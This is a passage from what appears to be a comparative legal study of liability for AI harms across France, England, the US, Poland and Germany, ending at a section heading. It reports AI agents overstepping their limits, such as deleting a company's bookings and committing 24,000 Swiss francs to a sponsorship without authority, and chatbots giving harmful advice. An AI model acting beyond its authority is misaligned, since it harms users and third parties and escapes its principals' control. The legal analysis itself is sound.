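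The requirement that an activity be uncommon works against the victims of a successful technology. A product with a thousand users might carry strict liability, but few people are exposed to it. Once it has hundreds of millions of users, far more accidents happen, but the rule no longer applies because using the product has become common. A company could even shorten its period of strict liability by giving the product away to spread its use.

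The fairness argument for exempting common activities from strict liability fits driving better than AI. A driver who hits another car could as easily have been hit, but a patient who receives a wrong dose from a chatbot poses no comparable danger to its developer. The argument that people share in the benefits is stronger, although it has little force for someone who never used the system, such as a motorist whose rental booking an AI agent deleted. Shavell calls the restriction to uncommon activities mistaken and would make people pay for the harm their activities cause, however common those activities are. Henson's revised test would also drop common use as a factor. In states that still follow the Second Restatement, a judge could find that a very grave risk outweighs wide use, but under the Third Restatement wide use is decisive.

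### Claims in court by December 2026

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro said in July 2026 that someone would try such a claim sooner or later. Hugging Face may have been the company best placed to try, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue over the breach, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

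People who did sue chose other grounds. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. Tamlyn Hunt asked a federal court to pause ChatGPT in Hawaii. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he relied on product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They described the companies' technology as catastrophically dangerous, but sued under California's unfair competition law and asked for an injunction.

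Like a claim over an abnormally dangerous activity, a product defect claim can succeed without proof of carelessness, but the claimant does not have to persuade a judge that a whole industry is as dangerous as blasting. State legislatures could remove the need to persuade a judge by declaring that particular uses or capabilities of AI carry strict liability. Porcaro recommends that they do this. Ramakrishnan accepts that they have the power but doubts that they should use it.

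## France: liability for things in one's keeping

French law makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, whether or not those things are dangerous. Victims therefore avoid the dispute over danger that claimants face in Italy and the United States. They have to prove the harm, show that a thing played a part in it, and identify the thing's keeper, which is the hardest of the three when the thing is software.

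### How one sentence became a general rule

The rule rests on the first paragraph of Article 1242 of the Civil Code (numbered 1384 until 2016). It makes a person liable for harm he does himself and for harm done by people he must answer for or by things in his keeping. Warsmann, a member of the National Assembly, quoted it in a 2025 bill as the main rule in force, but the drafters of 1804 meant it only as a reference to the articles that follow, on animals and defective buildings (Wagner 2012, *Custodian's Liability*).

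For most of the nineteenth century, people injured by machines therefore had to prove fault. On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil cases, ruled on the death of a mechanic in a tugboat boiler explosion. The lower courts had traced the explosion to a faulty weld, and nobody could show that the employer was to blame. The court treated the neglected sentence as itself a basis for a claim. According to Wagner, this first version of the rule still rested on presumed fault, which a defendant could in theory disprove. Two years later a statute removed workplace accidents from the rule, but the new reading survived.

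The *Jand'heur* case of 13 February 1930 concerned a lorry that had seriously injured a pedestrian. The court held that a keeper must prove force majeure or another external cause for which he was not responsible to escape liability, and that proving he was careful is not enough. According to mafr.fr's *Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur*, proof of keeping replaced proof of fault.

Liability depended on who the keeper was. In *Franck*, decided on 2 December 1941, a thief had taken a doctor's car and fatally injured a postman with it. The court defined the keeper as the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. The doctor had lost all three, so he was no longer the keeper, although he still owned the car.

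French judges did all this by broad interpretation. In the Zeppelin case, German judges refused to extend a detailed railway act to an airship, whereas French judges derived from one vague sentence a general rule that would have covered it. The French legislature still passed separate acts for aircraft in 1924, cable cars in 1941, road accidents in 1985 and defective products in 1998. A law course from the Université d'Orléans therefore calls the general rule residual, since it applies only where no special regime does, and the victim cannot choose between them. The second paragraph of Article 1242 also makes an exception for fires, for which the victim must prove fault. If a battery fire in a data centre spread to the building next door, the neighbour might have a better claim in Poland than in France.

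### The exploding oxygen cylinder

In 1956 the Cour de cassation dealt with a case in which a cylinder of liquid oxygen had exploded while a carrier was unloading it, and the expert could not find the cause. On a simple reading of the 1941 test, the carrier was the keeper because he was handling the cylinder. The court instead considered the manufacturer to be the keeper, since the manufacturer had retained supervision and control because of the special nature of the containers. A carrier can decide where to put a cylinder and how to strap it down, but he cannot check the gas or the metal inside.

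Legal scholars call this a division between keeping a thing's structure (how it is made) and keeping its behaviour (how somebody uses it). The courts apply the division to things with a dynamism of their own that can become dangerous. According to Delebecque's university course *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, they applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003.

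The division helps victims most when nobody knows what went wrong. The University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Producer's liability* summarises a 1981 ruling, *Pouyanne v Volcker*, under which the keeper of the structure must show that an external force caused the harm. A manufacturer that keeps the structure is therefore liable for an explosion whose cause remains unknown.

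### Whether a program is a thing

A factory robot is clearly a thing, and a self-driving car comes under the 1985 act on road accidents. A language model has no body, so it is uncertain whether Article 1242 covers it. One argument for coverage is that the code refers to "things" without requiring them to be physical. Another is that judges have rejected nearly every limit scholars proposed. Delebecque reports that they refused to restrict the article to dangerous things or to make it depend on whether a human hand was guiding the thing. They have applied it to the floor of a flat. Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, thinks the article could apply to AI systems, and Beticka (2025), in *Rapport guinéen*, lists liability for things among the possible grounds for AI claims in Guinea.

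The French Ministry of Justice's *Reform bill on civil liability* (2017) would limit the keeper's strict liability to "corporeal things". Someone harmed by a chatbot's answers would then have to base a strict liability claim on the server it runs on, whose keeper may be a cloud company with no influence over those answers. The bill has not become law. In 2021 the government reformed the law on guarantees first, which, as Knetsch (2022) noted, seemed to make the reform of civil liability a lower priority. Belgium, whose old code had the same sentence as the French one, has limited its rule to physical things since January 2025.

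The EU's definition of AI does not settle whether an AI system is a thing under the Civil Code. Binctin (2025), in *Rapport français*, the French report on copyright for a congress in Seoul, has no doubt that the AI Act's definition is the legal one in France. But that definition describes what a system does, and a system can infer outputs from inputs whether or not it is legally a thing.

Information poses a more serious difficulty. If a chatbot's wrong answer counted as the action of a program, a misplaced road on a printed map, which is certainly a thing, could count as the action of the map. Publishers would then be strictly liable for every misprint that caused an accident. A court could avoid this by applying the rule only to programs that carry out operations themselves. The rule would then be more likely to cover the PocketOS agent than a chatbot that gives advice.

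The victim must also show that the thing was the instrument of the harm. The 2017 bill, which follows much of the case law on this point, presumes this when a moving thing touches the person or property harmed. In other cases, the victim must prove that the thing was defective or that its position, state or behaviour was abnormal. In 2012, for example, a man who tripped over a low white wall in a supermarket car park lost his case because the wall was in good condition and easy to see. Since software never touches anyone, a victim of an AI system with no physical body would always have to prove a defect or abnormality. Le Club des juristes expects this to be difficult because the algorithms are so complex.

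Abnormality may be easier to prove when the mistake is obvious. In 2005 the Cour de cassation inferred that a glass panel was defective from the fact that it broke when somebody walked into it, so the victim did not have to explain how the glass was made. An answer that recommends ten times the right dose is arguably abnormal on its face too. A single rejected loan application doesn't show that the scoring software made a mistake, so an applicant who suspects one would need figures on how the software treats other applicants. A 2023 ruling also helps victims prove causation. A seven-year-old boy fell from the fifth floor of a building and struck his head on a metal rod at the end of the banister, which had lost its protective ball. The rod had not made him fall, but the court held that it is enough for an abnormal thing to contribute to the accident in any way.

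Delebecque writes that in principle the article covers all damage, except in areas with special rules, so the car-rental firms' lost income would not be excluded merely because it is financial. It is still unclear how judges would value such losses. The Paris court of appeal's practice sheet *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?* (June 2025) noted that there was not yet settled case law on economic harm from AI and that the French legislation was going to change.

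### Use, direction and control among three companies

If a court accepts that a program is a thing, it must decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is its keeper. Delebecque explains that an owner who hands a thing to someone else remains its keeper as long as he can still control how that person uses it. The owner of a lawnmower who entrusted it to a third party remained its keeper, as did a company that hired out a vehicle with a driver. In 2020 the court held that an eleven-year-old who had used a gun without its owners' knowledge had not acquired direction and control of it, because the owners could have secured it or kept him out of the room.

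These rulings suggest that who counts as the keeper depends on how the developer supplies its model. A developer that offers a model as an online service can change it, restrict it or cut off a customer, and so resembles the owner of the lawnmower. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it has no more control afterwards than the maker of a hammer, and the company that runs the copy is probably the keeper.

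In the PocketOS case, each company had part of what the 1941 test requires. PocketOS had the use of the agent and gave it its task. The company behind Cursor decided which tools the agent could reach and when it had to ask for permission. Anthropic had determined how the model tends to respond and could replace it with a new version. But for nine seconds, none of them controlled the agent in any ordinary sense. *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, an article from Quebec, quotes the view that a robot able to decide without human control is hard to treat as a simple tool of its maker, operator or owner.

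PocketOS might therefore argue that it lost control of the agent, just as the doctor lost control of his car. The argument is weak, because in 1941 a person had taken over the car and become its keeper. When an agent exceeds its instructions, no other person takes over, because the agent has no legal personality. A court would probably find that one of the companies was still the keeper. PocketOS also could not defend itself by pleading that it did not understand the software. According to a practitioners' book from Éditions ENI, technical incompetence does not free a keeper from liability, and Wagner notes that even infants can be keepers.

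### Training, prompting and the structure of a model

The division between structure and behaviour looks like a way to share liability among these companies. The developer would be keeper of the structure, because training fixes the model's internal values, and the user would be keeper of the behaviour, because the user writes the instructions. Éditions ENI accepts that a designer can be liable as keeper of the structure when a thing has its own dynamism. A learned system also resembles the oxygen cylinder in the respects that mattered in 1956, since its user cannot inspect the inside and it can do harm without anyone mishandling it.

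Le Club des juristes reports a different proposal, in which the hardware maker would be the keeper of the physical structure and the software developer the keeper of the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. This works for a delivery robot, where one accident may come from a broken wheel and another from software that mistakes a child for a shadow. For a chatbot it leaves only the developer, since there is no separate body to keep and the scheme has no place for the user's instructions. So the same training counts as structure in one proposal and as behaviour in the other, whereas the steel of a cylinder is clearly structure.

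The reason is that a model's training and input together produce all of its output, rather than each producing a separate part. When a cylinder explodes, an expert can at least look separately for a crack in the metal and for signs that the carrier dropped it. Suppose instead that a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of complaints "whatever it takes", and the agent deletes them all. A milder instruction might have prevented this, and so might training the agent to ask before deleting. The deployer's standing instructions, which the manager never sees, may also have contributed.

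A developer can run an AI model thousands of times with altered instructions and measure how often a failure occurs. Éditions ENI therefore goes too far, at least for developers, in calling it materially impossible to establish when an AI system made its decision and under what constraint. But an injured person has no access to the version of the model that did the harm, and the company may have replaced it since. Even good figures would only show how much each factor raised the probability of failure, while the division between structure and behaviour requires knowing which was responsible in the particular case.

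Judges made the distinction to help victims, but it could then work against them, because a developer who is sued would blame the instruction and a user who is sued would blame the training.

One solution is to apply *Pouyanne v Volcker* to developers, so that a developer has to pay unless it proves force majeure. French courts define this narrowly, as an external event that the defendant could neither foresee nor resist. In 2016 they refused to accept it where a passenger had tried to climb back onto a departing train, because the railway regularly met such behaviour and could have prevented it. Developers also regularly meet careless instructions, and even hidden commands that attackers place on web pages. Neither these nor the model's own unpredictability, which is not external, would excuse them. But in 2018 the courts treated attacks by strangers on passengers as force majeure, so a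 developer might escape liability for some deliberate misuse. For most other accidents, the developer alone would pay, even when a careless user had contributed more to them.

Courts could also treat the companies as joint keepers. In a 1984 case, several minors smoked together and threw their cigarettes on the ground, starting a fire, and the court held them to be common keepers of the cigarettes. However, keeping normally belongs to one person at a time, and those minors were all doing the same thing in the same place, whereas a developer may have trained a model a year before a clerk typed a request into it. A victim may not need joint keeping if one keeper is clear. According to Wagner, a third party who also caused the loss is liable to the victim alongside the keeper, as in Poland.

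The 30 national reports on civil liability at the Seoul congress led to similar ideas. According to Association Henri Capitant's account, *73èmes Journées internationales à Séoul* (2025), the discussion identified liability for the risk that an AI activity creates, presumptions of causation, and stronger joint liability to spare victims from untangling who did what. The French scholar André Lucas expects the existing law to cope if the legislature makes a few adjustments, such as a statutory presumption of causation, stricter duties of transparency, and a narrower defence for producers when science could not yet detect the defect. The presumption would matter a good deal to the patient who took ten times the right dose, because under Article 1242, as under Article 2050 in Italy, he must prove that he acted on the chatbot's answer.

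## Employers' liability when software does the work

Article 1242 treats software, at most, as an object in somebody's keeping. But companies also use software for work that clerks, drivers and nurses used to do. If a worker carelessly injures somebody, the employer usually has to pay. The same rule would help victims of AI systems a lot, but vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the worker, and software cannot legally commit a wrong.

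### Relationship, wrong and link

A claimant normally has to show that the defendant employed the worker or had a relationship with him much like employment, that the worker committed a wrong, and that the wrong was closely enough linked to the job. If a delivery driver on his round runs over a cyclist while reading a text message, his employer is liable. If he was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved into him, the employer is not liable, because the driver did nothing wrong. If he took the van without permission on a Sunday to move his sister's furniture, the employer can argue that the accident was unrelated to the job.

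In England, two Supreme Court rulings of 2020 show the limits of vicarious liability. Barclays was not liable for sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who examined job applicants for the bank, because he was in business on his own account. The supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against his employer, even though he had the data because of his job.

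American lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Courts separate employees from independent contractors by asking who controls the way the work is done. Someone who controls only the result has hired a contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*).

In France, the fifth paragraph of Article 1242 makes employers liable for harm that their employees cause in the functions they were hired to perform. Since a 1988 ruling, an employer can escape liability only if the employee acted outside those functions, without permission and for purposes unrelated to the job.

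Article 430 of the Polish code requires a subordinate who was at fault. Article 429 covers helpers who do not take instructions. It requires only that the helper acted unlawfully, according to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by specialists the European Commission appointed. But whoever hired the helper can escape liability by proving that they chose the helper carefully or used a professional.

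Germany is the exception among the five. Section 831 of its Civil Code makes the employer liable for its own presumed fault in choosing, equipping or supervising the worker. When a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, the building firm owes nothing under this section if it proves that it checked his record and supervised him properly. German claimants therefore prefer to sue in contract where they can, because section 278 makes a contracting party liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

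| System | What the worker must have done | Required link with the job | Can a careful employer escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Committed a wrong | Close connection with the authorised work | No |
| United States | Committed a wrong | Within the scope of employment | No |
| Poland, Article 430 | Caused harm through fault | While doing the assigned task | No |
| Germany, section 831 | Caused harm unlawfully, even without fault | While carrying out the task | Yes, by proving careful selection and supervision |
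| France, Article 1242 | Caused harm through fault | Within his functions, read widely | No |

All five rules refer to a person who does the work. Austria's rule is different and makes an employer liable for harm caused by a helper who is unfit for the task or whom the employer knows to be dangerous. If an Austrian court extended that rule to software, it would have to decide whether the program as a whole was unfit, which is easier to establish from test results than the cause of a single mistake.

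### The English Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

The drafters reject vicarious liability for AI itself. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the reasoning, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for staff who use AI carelessly, and according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the analysis is the same as for any other mistake at work.

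A claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to show that a person was careless. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's account of what the statement means for hospitals, lists the likely failings. A professional may use a tool without understanding it or pass on its output without proper checks, and the organisation may buy it without due diligence. A professional may even be careless for not using AI, for example a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. But if a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the claim against the clinician fails, and so does any vicarious claim based on it.

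The drafters compare an autonomous system with a child when considering the developer's own liability. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, writes that a child's deliberate act usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability merely because its system had "chosen" the harmful step. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the panel's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. The comparison with a child is less generous to victims than a comparison with an employee, since an adult is liable for harm a child does only if the adult was careless.

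#### Duties that cannot be delegated

After a public consultation, the drafters added a passage on non-delegable duties. Someone with such a duty may give the work to others, including independent contractors, but remains liable if they do it badly. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a pupil who suffered a severe brain injury in a swimming lesson that her school had contracted out. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could owe her such a duty. It limited such duties mainly to claimants who are vulnerable, are in the defendant's care and have no control over how the defendant arranges the work.

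Mandagere's examples include the treatment of hospital patients, an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, and dangerous operations on the highway. The drafters then imagine an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, buying a diagnostic AI tool from an outside developer. If the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is integral to the care it has taken on. According to *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the trust could then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 act, unless their contract prevents it.

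This helps patients considerably, but it is unclear how much it helps when nobody was careless. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement as making the holder of the duty liable even if it was not negligent in using the AI. In *Woodland*, however, the holder of the duty is liable for the negligence of whoever did the delegated work. If the developer tested its tool properly and the tool still failed, a trust could argue that it is not liable because nobody was negligent. The drafters' example avoids this problem because it assumes that the developer was at fault. A court would have to decide whether a tool's mistake can be treated like a contractor's negligence, which is the same difficulty that blocks vicarious liability.

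Non-delegable duties are also rare. A bank's customers are not in anyone's care in the relevant sense, and neither is a car-rental firm whose bookings an agent deleted.

### Replacing a person with a program

Many scholars think it would be unfair if a business could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Under the Expert Group's version of this argument, the principle of functional equivalence, a business that uses autonomous technology as it would use a human helper should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the human. The group's example is a hospital whose surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and injures a patient. The hospital would have to pay for comparable misconduct by a surgeon, so the group thinks it should pay for the injury caused by the robot too.

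Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues raise the same possibility for Poland, where strict liability for others could be extended to AI that replaces human helpers, such as customer-service chatbots. Article 430 can already make an employer liable when an employee supervises an AI system badly, but they point out that it doesn't help someone harmed by behaviour that no employee caused. The extension would prevent firms from avoiding liability by giving the task to a program.

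The argument is persuasive, but the protection it gives depends on the national rule it copies. The Expert Group wants the hospital to be liable for harm done by the robot even though the hospital "complied with all possible duties of care". Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, a hospital that had carefully chosen and supervised a human surgeon would not be liable in tort, so equal treatment would mean it was not liable for the robot either. A German patient would need the contract rule in section 278 to be extended to robots, as some German scholars have proposed.

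Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reaches a similar result through American agency law. Lior compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" agent, one who has no money to pay damages, so the human principal pays instead. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do none of this. Lior uses the comparison to defend strict liability for AI accidents. But an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, not for every harm they cause. If a careful driver hits a cyclist who swerved, neither the driver nor the firm is liable. A rule that made the firm pay whenever its driving software hit a cyclist would be stricter than the rule for human drivers, so it would need a reason beyond equal treatment.

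In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) keeps the requirement that a wrong was committed. A machine would be a "pure legal agent", whose conduct a court can judge although the machine has no rights, duties or legal personality. The business that deployed it would be liable for tortious harm it caused in the course of deployment. Huberman argues that negligence law judges outward conduct against an objective standard, without considering whether somebody was a bad person. A court can therefore find that a car drove badly without deciding whether the car has a mind. The theory covers machines with a body, such as self-driving cars and care robots. Applying it to a program that only gives answers would need further argument.

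#### When an agent departs from its task

Yao uses employment law to reach the opposite result for some accidents. American courts hold an employer liable for an employee's detour, a small deviation from the job, but not for a "frolic", a substantial departure for the employee's own purposes. Yao argues that an AI agent which changes its own goals without checking with its user is on a computational frolic, so the user is no longer liable and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to drift.

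Yao does not treat every unwanted act as a frolic. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to the man's goal, and compares the agent to an independent contractor who chooses his own methods. The developer or deployer that gave the agent no spending limit or confirmation step would be liable, unless the man had knowingly given it authority to pay. A companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, however, would be on a frolic, because nothing in the log connects that behaviour to the user's aim.

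This is a sensible way to protect an ordinary person with a personal assistant, but it works less well for a business that uses an agent to serve other people. An employee on a frolic is pursuing his own affairs, like the driver moving his sister's furniture. An agent has no affairs of its own, and its drift results from its training, its instructions and the material it encounters, all of which are part of the tool that the business chose to use. If drift ended a hospital's liability, the hospital would escape liability when its software behaved worst, and the patient would have to sue a developer with whom she had never dealt. A California statute that Yao cites takes a different approach, barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

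### A triage nurse and the program that replaces her

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with jaw pain and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack. The triage nurse, who decides how urgently each patient needs a doctor, mistakes her symptoms for toothache, asks no further questions and tells her to wait. Two hours later the woman has a cardiac arrest and suffers brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

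The nurse is an employee, a competent nurse would have asked more questions, and she made the mistake while doing her job. The hospital is therefore vicariously liable in England and the United States, and in Poland under Article 430. In Germany it could try to prove that it selected and supervised her carefully, but the patient would also have a claim in contract. In France, a separate statute covers medical accidents and generally requires fault, and a clinic is liable for the faults of its employed staff.

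Suppose the hospital has replaced the nurse with a program. The woman types in her symptoms, and the program gives her the same low priority. No employee made the decision, so she cannot base a claim on an employee's wrongful decision. Her lawyer would look for someone else who was careless, such as a manager who bought the program without checking how well it recognises heart attacks in women, or a receptionist who saw that she was grey and sweating but left her in the queue because the screen showed a low priority.

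In England the non-delegable duty would help her, since triage is as much a part of hospital care as diagnosis. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, lists triage among the uses of AI and says its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI. It also treats AI as a support for clinical judgement unless somebody has explicitly authorised the AI to do more, so the blame may move to a clinician who remains nominally in charge. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has warned that they could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

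In Poland she could rely on the contract, if she had one, because the hospital would have to disprove its fault. But Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues note that contract claims there generally cover only financial loss, so she could not use one to recover for her suffering. In the United States she would have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps in choosing the program.

She must also prove that a better decision would have prevented the harm. Mandagere reports that English courts may treat a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant should have recorded the relevant inputs but did not, and that experts may be able to fill some gaps by testing the system. The Expert Group goes further and proposes that missing logs create a presumption in the victim's favour.

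### What the program lacks

#### A standard of care

To extend vicarious liability to the triage program, a court would need to decide when the program has done its job badly. The obvious measure is a competent nurse, but the program received only a few typed sentences, while a nurse would have seen the patient's face. If the court compares the program with a nurse who saw only the typed text, the patient loses some of the protection she had before. It seems fairer to compare it with a nurse at the desk, because the hospital decided to do without one.

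The Expert Group discussed the standard but reached no final conclusion. It leaned towards using the human standard until the technology prevents harm better than people do, and then the performance of comparable technology on the market. If a robot's cut is twice as long as a surgeon's would have been, misconduct is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the court would ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine. That question concerns the hospital's own care, so vicarious liability adds little once the software is better than people.

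Replacing nurses with a program could make patients safer but leave those it harms without a claim. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, nurses would carelessly misjudge 20 serious cases and the program misjudges 8. All 20 victims of the nurses would have had a claim against the hospital, but the 8 victims of the program have none if no better program was available. They would have claims if courts judged each decision separately against what a competent nurse would have done. The hospital would still pay less in total than before, so this would hardly discourage it from using the safer program.

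#### A job description

A court can describe the job of a program that only does triage. The job of a general-purpose assistant at the same hospital is harder to describe, since it may sort patients in the morning and advise a visitor about her own tablets in the afternoon because she asked. With a human worker, a court compares the act with the work the employer assigned, and the worker's motive often decides doubtful cases, as it did for the Morrisons auditor. A program has no grudge against its employer and no private purpose, so a court can't use motive to decide whether the program was doing its job.

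Old cases suggest that a hospital should not avoid liability for its AI assistant just by narrowing the assistant's job in its instructions, for example by forbidding it to discuss medicines. In 1862 an English court held an omnibus company liable for a driver who had obstructed a rival's bus, although the company had forbidden its drivers to do so, because he was still doing his job, if in a forbidden way. An assistant that answers a visitor's forbidden medical question at the hospital's help desk is arguably in the same position. Otherwise a business could turn any mistake into a departure from the job by adding another line to the instructions.

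#### One employer

A nurse may work only for the hospital, but a program that does the nurse's work may belong to a software company that built it on another company's model, and either company can change how the program behaves without the hospital's involvement. English courts have dealt with a comparable problem when one firm lends a worker to another. In a case from the 1940s, a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured somebody. The House of Lords held that the board was still the driver's employer, because the hirers could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane.

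By that test the software company looks more like the employer than the hospital does, since the hospital only supplies patients. The American control test also favours the hospital, and more strongly the more independently the program works. This defeats the purpose of the comparison, which was to make a business that replaces its staff with software liable for what the software does. In its separate proposal for strict liability, the Expert Group drew a similar distinction between the operator who decides on the use of a system and the operator who continuously defines its features, and would put liability on whichever has more control. Another option is to hold both liable, so that a patient could claim from the hospital without first investigating the supply chain. The English Court of Appeal accepted in 2005 that two firms can be vicariously liable for one worker's carelessness.

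#### Someone to sue or dismiss

A victim can sue a careless nurse as well as the hospital, and the hospital can dismiss her, so she has her own reasons to be careful. Software has no assets to pay damages, but this matters less than it may seem, because victims usually claim from the employer anyway. French courts have held since 2000 that an employee who stays within the limits of his task is generally not personally liable to the victim, and the employer still pays. Under Roman law, which treated slaves as property, a master had to pay for a slave's wrong or hand the slave over to the victim. The Expert Group mentions this rule as possible historical support for liability for machines, but a copy of a triage program would be worth nothing to an injured patient.

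An employer's power to dismiss is harder to replace when software does the work. A hospital can stop using a program, but it can rarely retrain it, and only the developer can correct it for every hospital that uses it. The developer has a reason to make that correction if a hospital that pays a patient can recover the money from it. Clyde & Co therefore advise hospitals buying AI tools to obtain robust indemnities, which are promises by the supplier to cover such losses. A small hospital buying from a very large company may not be able to get one.

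## Court rulings on chatbots, screening software and AI agents

The hospital's triage program is an invented example. The closest real rulings concern money, job applications and access to a website, and none involved a physical injury. In each case, the court had to decide whether the software, or the company behind it, fitted an existing legal category.

### A trading program and its programmer

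Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Six days later, a customer's trading program sold ether for bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market price. The customer, B2C2, received more than 3,000 bitcoin from two other users. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

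According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the orders on the exchange. The program's designer, the company's director Maxime Boonen, had given it a fixed fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would keep running when there were too few orders.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a contract doctrine much older than computers. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the doctrine applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows this. Two programs had made these contracts without a person watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

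According to the law firm WongPartnership, four of the five judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The court found that the programmer, Boonen, did not have this knowledge. According to Asia Law Network, it also held that the mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about the contract. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust. The ruling on liability is final because the court is Singapore's highest.

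The reasoning depends on the kind of software. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and that it could not develop its own responses. A judge could therefore work back from a price to what Boonen had in mind when he set it.

With a learned system this is much harder. A trained model can also be deterministic, if its operator removes the randomness from its outputs, but nobody has chosen those outputs. Suppose B2C2 had told a general-purpose model to sell ether at the best price available. The model's developer would have known nothing about the trades, and Boonen would have known only his own instruction. A court could still ask what he learned or should have learned while the system was running, because if it counted only what he actually knew, a trader could protect himself by never checking.

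The ruling also leaves open whether the programmer or the deployer matters, because Boonen's company was both. If a bank bought its trading program from a software firm, a court would have to choose between them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the answer stated that the airline accepted no applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at the ordinary price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the reduction, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

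In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Unlike many tort rules, this one covers pure economic loss. It would not help the car-rental firms, because they lost their bookings through a deletion, not by relying on a false statement.

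Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The argument was odd because employers are usually liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

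The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot because the airline offered it to customers on its own site. Nobody discussed who had built it, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of software it was. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a program.

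The result would probably be the same if a learned chatbot gave a wrong answer about fares, since an airline knows its fares and can check the chatbot's answers. But Rivers had little evidence about whether the airline had been careless, and the airline offered none about how it had tested the chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have compared two parts of the same website. A better-prepared company could present its tests and point to a clear warning beside the chat window. It would also be harder to show that a passenger reasonably relied on a general-purpose chatbot's answer about whether it was safe to fly after an operation. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

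### A false answer and a promise in Hangzhou

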